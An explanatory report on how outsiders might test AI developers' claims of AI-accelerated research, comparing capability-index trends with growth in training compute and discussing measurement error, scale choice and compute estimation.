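# Testing claims of AI research speedup against capability gains that training compute does not explain

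## The claim, the test and the terms they use

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build large AI models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, by running a learning procedure over enormous amounts of data on many thousands of chips. Building a better model takes research. Staff propose a change to the procedure or the data, write code to try it, run experiments, and keep the change if it helps. During 2026 these companies gave a growing share of that work to their own models, and they say the research now goes faster as a result.

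If they are right, the effect could compound, since faster research yields better models, which could speed up the research again. People in the field call this loop recursive self-improvement. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) starts the history of the idea with the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines. Whether such a loop has begun depends on how much AI adds to AI research today, and most of the evidence on that comes from the companies themselves.

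OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) is a good example of the claim. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks, such as programming) for every day of human work in its research organisation. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown a lot. The company said that agents seemed to be "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but warned that the overall pace would probably not rise as much as these counts.

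The warning matters because the counts measure activity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) includes the possibility that more automation may now be needed just to keep the present pace. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts its evidence into inputs, process and outputs, but two of the three outputs are lines of code changed and experiments. Only the third, an internal index of model capability, concerns what the models can do.

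Outsiders can't check the activity counts, since the commit logs and productivity data belong to the companies. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that outsiders struggle to get a sense of the speed of research because most of it happens inside the laboratories. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anyone can, however, examine the models once they are on sale.

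### The test in four steps

An outsider with only the models to go on can still make an indirect check.

1. Measure the capability trend. Put the developer's successive models on one scale, a capability index, which statisticians infer from results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Then read off how many points a year the best score gains. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, puts the rise of its own index at 14 points a year since September 2024, for the best models of all developers together.
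2. Estimate the compute trend: how fast the number of arithmetic operations that go into training each model has grown.
3. Subtract the capability gain that this growth in compute would have produced by itself. The remainder is the algorithmic residual. It holds every other cause of progress, including whatever AI contributes to the research.
4. Work out how large a residual the developer's claim predicts, and compare that with the residual from step three.

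Suppose a developer's index rose 10 points a year before AI did much of the research, and growth in training compute accounts for 5 of those points, leaving a residual of 5. The developer then claims that AI has doubled the speed of its research. If compute keeps growing at the same pace and nothing else changes, the residual should rise to 10 and the index should gain 15 points a year. A fourfold speedup would mean a residual of 20 and a gain of 25 points. A speedup of 1.2 would mean a gain of 11 points, which is hard to distinguish from 10 with only a handful of models and noisy scores. An outsider therefore has a fair chance of catching a developer who claims a fourfold speedup when there was no speedup, but very little chance of catching one who claims 1.2. The main question about the test is how large a claimed speedup must be, between those extremes, for the test to detect a false claim.

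The check also detects a speedup late. A speedup inside the company shows up only after a model that benefited from it has been built and scored, and outsiders must then wait for the release. Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, while METR's figure was 1.9. METR attributed the difference to newer models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

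### Six quantities

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model | A run of 10^26 FLOP has ten times the training compute of a run of 10^25 |
| Research compute | Compute that goes into experiments and other research work, outside the final training run of a released model | A thousand small runs that compare two ways of filtering data |
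| Algorithmic efficiency | How much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute | After a threefold gain, a third of the compute suffices for the same score |
| Effective compute | Training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year | Four times the compute at three times the efficiency makes twelve times the effective compute |
| Labour uplift | How many times more work researchers get done with AI help than without it | A researcher who does four days' work in one day has an uplift of 4 |
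| Research speedup | How many times faster algorithmic efficiency improves than it would without AI help | Efficiency that would have tripled in a year triples in six months: a speedup of 2 |

The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading. Epoch AI prefers "software progress", because better training data may account for more of the gain than better algorithms. Its example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which does much better than the older GPT-3 on a well-known test of general knowledge with about the same training compute. The gain counts as efficiency whether it came from the code or the data.

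Labour uplift and research speedup are easy to confuse, but they can differ greatly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that, in informal polls, Anthropic staff with access to the company's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. Over roughly the same period, the company's capability index rose 1.9 times as fast as before. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers. Even if every answer were right, though, the two numbers would not have to agree.

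One reason research speeds up by less than the labour uplift is that it needs experiments as well as people, and the supply of chips limits experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which efficiency progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. If research compute stays fixed, a labour uplift of 12 makes progress 3.9 times as fast, and an uplift of 4 makes it 2.1 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, but the speedup is smaller than the uplift as long as labour's exponent is below one. A second reason, given by OpenAI, is that the tasks AI does worst take up more and more of the researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

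The 1.9 is a ratio of total yearly gains, and part of each gain comes from growth in training compute, so it isn't a research speedup either. In the invented example above, a research speedup of 2 raised the total only from 10 points to 15, a ratio of 1.5. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that doubling overall progress takes more than doubling the research work, because AI adds no chips by itself.

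Uplift is also hard to measure by asking people. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that six people with agents are worth ten without, an uplift of about 1.7. Applying Greenblatt's exponent gives a research speedup of 1.3. The companies and the questions differ, so 1.7 and 12 are not rival measurements of the same thing. Still, a developer could quote either sort of number in good faith, and the predicted residual would be very different depending on which one they used.

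### The ancestor in economics

Economists have been subtracting inputs from growth in this way since the 1950s, under the name of growth accounting. Robert Solow, in *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957), wanted to know how much of the growth in American output came from having more machines and more workers. He weighted the growth of each input by its share of national income and took the result away from the growth of output:

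residual = growth of output − (capital's share × growth of capital) − (labour's share × growth of labour)

If output grows 4% a year, capital 3% with a share of one third, and labour 1.5% with a share of two thirds, then each input contributes one percentage point of growth and the residual is the remaining two. Output per hour of work roughly doubled between 1909 and 1949, and Solow attributed about seven eighths of the increase to the residual, which he called technical change. A year earlier, in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870*, Moses Abramovitz had found a similarly large residual and called it a "measure of our ignorance" about the causes of growth.

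The AI version has the same form:

residual = yearly rise of the index − (*b* × yearly growth of training compute)

Here compute growth is measured in powers of ten, and *b* is the number of index points gained from a tenfold increase in training compute at fixed efficiency. Effective compute is the product of training compute and efficiency, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. If the index rises linearly with that sum, the analyst can subtract the contribution of training compute to get the residual. Abramovitz's caution also applies, because anything the analyst omits or measures badly ends up in the residual. An outsider who underestimates the growth of a developer's training compute will get too large a residual and may credit AI with gains that came from the extra compute.

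Other features of Solow's method do not carry over to AI. He could take his weights from the national accounts by assuming that competitive markets pay capital and labour what they contribute. No market price shows how much compute contributes to a benchmark score, so the analyst has to estimate *b* from the models, often the same few models whose progress is in dispute. Solow also had four decades of annual figures for a whole economy, while a developer releases only a few models a year. Finally, he assumed that technical change raised output in the same proportion for every mix of capital and labour. In AI, some improvements bring greater gains in larger training runs, as Epoch AI points out, and their effect then cannot be cleanly separated from the effect of compute.

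Solow also subtracted labour, whereas the AI test leaves researchers in the residual, along with their AI help and research compute, because all three affect capability through algorithmic efficiency. Isolating AI's share therefore requires a second round of accounting within the residual. Tadepalli sketches one in an equation and uses it to argue that growth in research compute brings AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half, compared with METR's estimate of about 80%.

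The four-step test combines existing methods. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for companies, governments and third parties to track. The fifth, which is closely related to the test, is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The paper says that large and sustained increases in compute efficiency are one signal to expect if AI helps researchers find improvements faster, but warns that the metric does not separate the possible causes of a gain. It also gives no predicted value to compare the metric with. METR's work at Anthropic comes closer to a full test. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models, found that the line steepened around October 2025, ruled out training compute as the cause, and then weighed the other possible causes.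 Step four of the test adds a calculation of how large a residual the developer's particular claim implies.

### Why the error could run either way

AI companies may exaggerate how much AI speeds up their research. Salvaggio discusses METR's findings alongside Anthropic's plan to go public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company could attract investors by saying that its product improves its own successor. Chan and colleagues expect leading companies to publish efficiency gains to advertise their products and attract talent, and lagging companies to hold back.

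A developer may also have reason to understate its AI speedup. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than compute or other inputs. These conditions are nearly the same as the four-step test. By the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely, which take money and time. In August 2026 it said it did not believe it had reached the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's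 models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

None of this proves that anyone skewed a number, and some statements fit neither motive well. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI said that its progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, accelerated steeply in 2026, but attributed this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute and only partly to automation. Anthropic's share prospectus is harder to interpret. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes its statement that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration. An investor can take that as a promise, but it also means that the company has not yet met the definition for the purposes of its safety policy.

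A useful test therefore has to catch errors in both directions and be fairly precise near a factor of two. METR's best guess for Anthropic's pace in October 2026 was about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. Cotra reads the report as showing that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, but the low end of that range is well below it.

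## Measuring how fast capability rises

The first step of the test needs a scale that covers all of a developer's models, and no single benchmark provides one. Models from a few years ago score near zero on a benchmark hard enough to separate this year's best models. Epoch AI observes that the best models usually get close to full marks within one to three years. The benchmark then can't separate those models either.

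School testing has long had the same problem. In PIRLS, an international assessment of children's reading, each child answers only some of the questions, but the organisers want to compare all the children and follow trends between rounds. They use item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that estimates both each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of answers. A pupil who gets half of a hard set right therefore scores higher than one who gets half of an easy set right.

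### From benchmark scores to one number

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar method to AI, with models in place of pupils and whole benchmarks in place of questions. Their formula is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

C_m is the capability of model *m*, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on its index. In WeirdML, models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, and in ARC-AGI, they solve abstract visual puzzles.

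| Model's index score | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models sharply if they are close to its difficulty, while WeirdML separates them more gently over a much wider range.

A computer searches for the combination of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best matches the real scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left release dates and training compute out of the fit, so any steady rise in capability with time or compute is not an assumption of the method.

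The fit can compare two models even when they have no benchmark in common. Take three mathematics tests for which Epoch AI lists scores: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and FrontierMath (much harder ones). Llama 2-70B, a model that Meta released in 2023, has a score only on GSM8K, where it got 70%. GPT-5 has scores only on the other two, including 91% on OTIS. GPT-4o mini took both GSM8K and OTIS, and scored 91% and 7%. Turning the formula round gives

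ln(score / (1 − score)) = α_b × (C_m − D_b)

When two models take the same test, the test's difficulty cancels out, so the gap between them is the difference of these logarithms divided by the slope. The difference between GPT-4o mini and Llama 2-70B on GSM8K is 2.31 − 0.85, or about 1.47. The difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini on OTIS is 2.31 + 2.59, or 4.90. With slopes of 0.16 for GSM8K and 0.21 for OTIS, which match Epoch's published scores for the three models, the first gap is about 9 points and the second a little over 23. GPT-5 is therefore between 32 and 33 points above Llama 2-70B.

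This chain is weak, though, because only five models in Epoch's list were tested on both benchmarks. All five scored above 80% on GSM8K and below 10% on OTIS, close to the flat ends of both curves, where a change of one percentage point moves the estimate a lot. The full index is more reliable because it also includes benchmarks of intermediate difficulty, which connect old models to new ones.

The fit can't determine the scale, so researchers have to choose the zero and the size of a unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale using a benchmark called WinoGrande. On their scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so one unit in the paper equals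 about 24 ECI points.

### The error on a single score

Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. In a table from the following weeks, Epoch AI estimated the model's ECI at 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. The interval is almost seven points wide, which is between five and six months of progress at the pace Epoch found for the period, about 15 points a year. It extends further above the estimate than below it.

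By September 2026, Epoch AI had revised the score to 153.06, and the interval had narrowed to less than four points. But the newest record-holder in the September table, Claude Fable 5, had an interval more than six points wide, from 159.33 to 165.76. The newest models tend to be the least precisely measured, and a recent research speedup would have to show up in their scores. If the slope were calculated from only the first and last models in a one-year window, a three-point error in the last model's score would change a slope of 15 points a year to 12 or 18.

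Including more models in the window reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Models scored on the same benchmarks share any error in the fit's estimates for those benchmarks, so their errors do not average out as independent errors would. Epoch's two anchor models have no intervals because every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

### Anthropic's private index

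Anthropic runs its own version, the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic explained that it started from Epoch's code and combined two datasets. The fit uses about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic enters each configuration of a model separately, such as with and without extended reasoning, and plots only the best one. For the error bars, it repeats the fit 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks.

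A score of 155 on one index does not correspond to 155 on the other. Few models and benchmarks link Anthropic's internal data to the public data, so the position of one set relative to the other is uncertain. Anthropic warns against comparing the scores directly. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation because they don't have the internal benchmarks or the results.

The ratio of two AECI slopes does not depend on the index's zero point or unit size, but it can still depend on which benchmarks the index includes. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models score higher on a software-only index than on the general ECI, and lower on a mathematics-only index. If a company's internal benchmarks lean towards the skills it works hardest on, its private index will rise faster than a broader one. Anthropic names the choice of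 benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, and concedes that using the capability benchmarks its staff already track is also a selection. To test how much the choice matters, it removed whole families of benchmarks and reported that the ratio of slopes stayed relatively stable.

### Two lines and a slope ratio

To look for a change in how fast scores rise, analysts usually use a two-piece linear fit, which joins two straight lines at a breakpoint *T*.

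index(*t*) = *a* + *s*₁ × *t* + (*s*₂ − *s*₁) × max(0, *t* − *T*)

The index rises at *s*₁ points a year before *T*, when the last term is zero, and at *s*₂ points a year after *T*. The slope ratio is *s*₂ / *s*₁.

Epoch AI tested for a change in the rate of improvement using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept only the 17 models that scored higher than every earlier one. It then tried 5,000 possible break dates, fitted the best pair of connected lines for each, and chose the date with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 after it, a slope ratio of 1.85.

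Epoch repeated the analysis on many resamples of its data to see how much the result depended on which models were included. The middle 90% of the ratios ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and of the break dates from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines fit better than one in about 80% to 90% of the resamples, depending on the criterion, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. A change of pace around 2024 is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain, even with four years of models from the whole industry.

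Ho and colleagues found almost the same thing on their paper's scale, with the slope rising from 0.352 to 0.689 a year in April 2024, a ratio of 1.95. In ECI points, those slopes are about 8 and 16 a year. The two results rest on largely the same data, so their agreement adds little evidence. In simulated data with no acceleration, Ho and colleagues' method reported one 38% of the time on average, and they recommend it only for flagging cases for closer study.

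Anthropic's procedure tries three breaks, one at each of the three models before the latest, instead of searching for the best one. When the break is this late, the second slope may depend on a single new model, so any error in that model's score directly affects the ratio. For Claude Mythos Preview, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending only on the choice of break.

### Three measures that bent and one that didn't

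Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked whether the 2024 bend also appeared in other measures. It used four:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time
- a mathematics index, built by IRT from individual questions
- an index built in the same way from WeirdML V2 results

Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. One was a line with an optional break, which Epoch included only if it improved the fit by more than a penalty for extra parameters (the Bayesian information criterion). Another used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and a separate line for the rest.

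Epoch chose between the curves by testing their forecasts, which guards against picking a flexible curve that fits old data closely but predicts badly. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of later ones, then added one more model and repeated the process. It chose the curve with the lowest error over the following six months, then dropped models one at a time to see whether the ranking changed.

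Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Overall, separate lines for reasoning models and other models described them best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch did not settle on a precise rate.

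A one-time jump in capability can distort a slope ratio. Suppose that models gain 10 points a year throughout, and that a single invention adds another 5 points at once. Two lines that have to meet cannot represent that step, so the fit will tend to show a steeper second slope even though the yearly pace never changed. The ratio also depends on how the analyst divides the models. In its later table, Epoch AI divided them by type and compared reasoning models at 14 points a year with non-reasoning models at 6, a ratio of 2.3. Dividing the models by date gave 1.85 on the same index for roughly the same event.

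A single straight line fitted the WeirdML V2 data best. Epoch suggests this is because the benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The benchmark also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a change in slope.

The other three measures are not fully independent of one another. The mathematics index includes FrontierMath and OTIS, which are also used in the ECI, and all three measures lean towards programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those subjects automatically, which makes them convenient targets for training. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check. AI research involves a lot of programming, so coding scores are relevant to a developer's claim about research, but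 a faster rise in those scores may reflect where the developer aimed its training, with no change in how fast its research goes.

### Does a point mean the same everywhere on the scale?

All these ratios assume that one point represents the same gain in capability near 150 as near 120. That equality comes from the logistic formula. An analyst could stretch the upper half of the scale, adjust the benchmark curves to match, and predict exactly the same scores. The models would keep their ranking, but the distances between them would change, which could change the ratios. A simple change of unit, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, would leave the ratios the same because it multiplies both slopes by the same number.

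The choice of scale can greatly change how much capability gains appear to accelerate. According to Epoch AI, five points on its index (ECI) corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, if the index rises by a steady 10 points a year, the horizon quadruples every year, say from 10 minutes to 40 and then to 160. The slope ratio between the two years is 1 in index points but 4 in minutes, because the yearly gain grows from 30 minutes to 120. Both scales rank the models in the same order, and the benchmark results don't show which scale measures equal steps in capability.

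Much less distortion than that would erase Epoch's finding. If each point above the April 2024 level represented only 0.54 times as much improvement as a point below it, the apparent acceleration from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year would disappear. The choice of benchmarks could cause such a distortion. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. If the hard benchmarks consist mostly of such problems, and new models are especially good at them, then the top of the scale measures a narrower set of abilities than the bottom.

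Epoch AI says the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It also says that the absolute size of a slope means nothing, but a relative change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. This reasoning mostly restates the assumption that equal increases in score represent equal progress.

The four-step test works even if equal steps on the index do not represent equal steps in capability, provided that the analyst converts the residual into compute. If the index rises 15 points a year, a tenfold increase in training compute is worth 10 points, and compute grows by half a power of ten (about 3.2-fold) a year, then compute explains 5 points. The residual is 10 points, as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have added. If that part of the scale were stretched to twice its length, the index would rise 30 points a year, and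 the residual and the value of a tenfold increase in compute would both be 20 points. The residual would therefore still equal one tenfold increase in compute.

Measuring algorithmic efficiency only requires judging when two models are equally capable. If a new model matches an old one with a tenth of the training compute, that result holds on every capability scale that ranks the two equal. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so each point may correspond to a fairly constant proportional increase in compute.

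This reply works, however, only if the analyst knows how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds for models as capable as the ones in dispute. A figure from much weaker models would leave the distortion in place. The reply also doesn't support a slope ratio quoted only in index points, such as METR's 1.9 for Anthropic. That ratio is valid only if a point represents the same gain in capability across the range that the models crossed.

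### Saturation and the METR cross-check

*A benchmark is a sensor* explains that each benchmark measures well only within a certain range of capability. A thousand questions of similar difficulty can detect small differences between models at that level, but hardly any differences elsewhere. Spreading the same number of questions across very different difficulties covers a wider range but leaves few questions at each level, so the results are noisy.

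Under the formula, a rise from 50% to 51% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 corresponds to about 0.2 index points, while a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to more than 3. Near saturation, one mislabelled question in a hundred can therefore affect the index as much as two or three months of progress. Faulty questions can also make a perfect score impossible, so that a model that has mastered the subject appears to fall short.

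New, harder benchmarks restore some precision, but slowly. Most models fail them at first, so their scores fall on the flat lower end of the curve, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. When Anthropic measured Claude Mythos Preview, most of the benchmarks it used were easier than the model's level, which widened the error on the model's score.

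METR's time horizon offers a partial check because it rates tasks by how long people take to do them, without inferring difficulty from the models. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predicted the logarithm of the horizon well (R² = 0.85). The horizon's growth also sped up in 2024. According to Ho and colleagues, METR's researchers saw its doubling time fall from about seven months to four, which makes growth about 75% faster. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration of 40%, beginning in October 2024. Like the ECI, both estimates show an acceleration, but its size again depends on the method.

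For recent models, the time-horizon check is much less precise than the index. Epoch's copy of METR's results gives Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval from 109 to 1,225. That interval spans about three and a half doublings, or some 17 ECI points at Epoch's rate of five points per doubling, while the ECI interval for the same model was 6 points wide. METR has since run short of tasks that are long enough. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current task set, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. That lower bound confirms that the horizon kept growing, but an analyst can't calculate a growth rate from it.

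## Estimating the training compute

The second step of the test is to estimate how fast a developer's training compute has grown. Developers of the leading closed models seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, describes two main methods. One is to count the arithmetic operations that training required, and the other is to work out how many the chips performed.

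### Counting operations and counting chips

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. So, for a model that uses all its parameters on every token (a dense model),

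training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's list of the largest models. The estimate is proportional to each input, so a token count that is 20% too high makes it 20% too high, and a parameter count that is also 20% too high makes it 44% too high.

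Errors can be much larger for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Only those active parameters belong in the formula. If a model uses an eighth of its parameters for each token, an analyst who enters the total will overestimate the compute eightfold.

The hardware method needs no information about the model itself:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation

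Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. They spend the rest of the time waiting for memory or the network. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs.

OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5, a large model it released in early 2025. Epoch AI estimated the hardware instead, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. It estimated that training used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in the usual 16-bit number format.

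| Factor | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 | 2.5 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 | 1.8 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 39% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 0.9 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 7.0 × 10^26 | 7.6 |

The three factors probably aren't all at the low end or all at the high end. If their errors are independent and each range covers the middle 80% of possibilities, the middle 80% for the total runs from 1.4 to 4.7 × 10^26, a factor of 3.4. An H100 also works about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so guessing the wrong number format could alone put the estimate off by a factor of two.

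### Epoch's figures and how far to trust them

Epoch AI counts operations where it can, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilisation. It labels an estimate "Confident" if it should be within a factor of 3 of the true value with 90% probability, "Likely" if within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" if within a factor of about 31. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP uses slightly different labels.

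| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Hardware and training time |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | High-precision | Parameters and data |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Anthropic's remarks about cost |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Comparison with other models |
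| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision | Hardware and training time |

Epoch AI's compute estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from a fallback method that is no use for this test because it infers compute from benchmark scores. Epoch fits a curve of benchmark score against compute for models with known compute, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute a model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores would typically have needed. When Epoch tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

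Estimating compute from benchmark scores is tolerable for most purposes, but here it makes the reasoning circular. If better research made a model unusually efficient, its scores would be high for its compute, and the curve would overestimate that compute. Subtracting that estimate would then remove the efficiency gain that the test is meant to detect. Epoch warns users to leave such figures out of any analysis of benchmarks against compute. The method can also underestimate compute. The list gives GPT-4.5 only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently from its benchmark scores, which is about a quarter of the middle estimate from the hardware.

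### Fivefold a year, but for which models?

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Its *Trends in AI* still gave the fivefold figure in the update of 5 November 2026. At a hypothetical rate of 10 index points per tenfold increase in compute, fivefold growth explains 7 points a year. The interval runs from 6 points to just under 8, so the uncertainty about the industry trend is fairly small.

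However, that trend follows the models with the most compute, which often don't have the highest scores. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that, in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Their compute therefore grew at most 1.6-fold a year, which accounts for about 2 points of annual improvement. If the index rises 15 points a year, the residual is 8 points using the industry trend but at least 13 using the compute of the best models. An analyst who applies the fivefold figure to a single developer could easily misstate the residual by 5 points or more.

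Growth in training compute may also change during the period the test must cover. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and it expects runs to reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. After that, developers would need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

Few public figures exist for the training compute of 2026 models. Epoch AI's list of large models has none from that year, and in mid-2026 the largest training run it knew of was for Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier and which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. None of the ten analyses in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from mid-September to mid-November 2026 estimates the training compute of a closed model. Outsiders can only guess the figure for a model such as Claude Mythos Preview. The fivefold trend is a weak substitute because it comes mostly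 from models that are older or more open.

### What counts as training

An analyst also has to decide which operations to count. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines compute as the operations needed to train the final version of a system. Under this definition, it is unclear whether several kinds of work count.

For recent models, reinforcement learning is the largest use of compute that a pretraining-only estimate leaves out. It is a part of post-training, the stage after pretraining, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what led to success. According to Epoch AI, until 2024 developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so leaving out post-training made little difference to the estimate. But by one estimate, post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would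 match a fixed amount of pretraining compute in eight months. An analyst who counted only pretraining would see no growth over that period, although total training compute would have roughly doubled.

Reinforcement learning also makes the hardware estimate less reliable, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which uses the chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining on the slightly weaker chips available in China. For reinforcement learning they assume 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix, which suggests that people outside the companies know little about it. If a cluster spends half its time at 40% utilisation and half at 10%, it averages 25%, so an analyst who assumes 40% throughout will overestimate the number of operations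 by a factor of 1.6.

Developers can also use one model to help train another. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. If the analyst counts only the smaller model's compute, efficiency appears to have improved about thirtyfold. If the analyst includes the teacher, the total is slightly more than the teacher's compute alone. Synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from, raises the same problem. For this reason, Ho and colleagues left out distilled models when they related their capability scores to compute. This is harder to do when a developer doesn't reveal which of its models are distilled.

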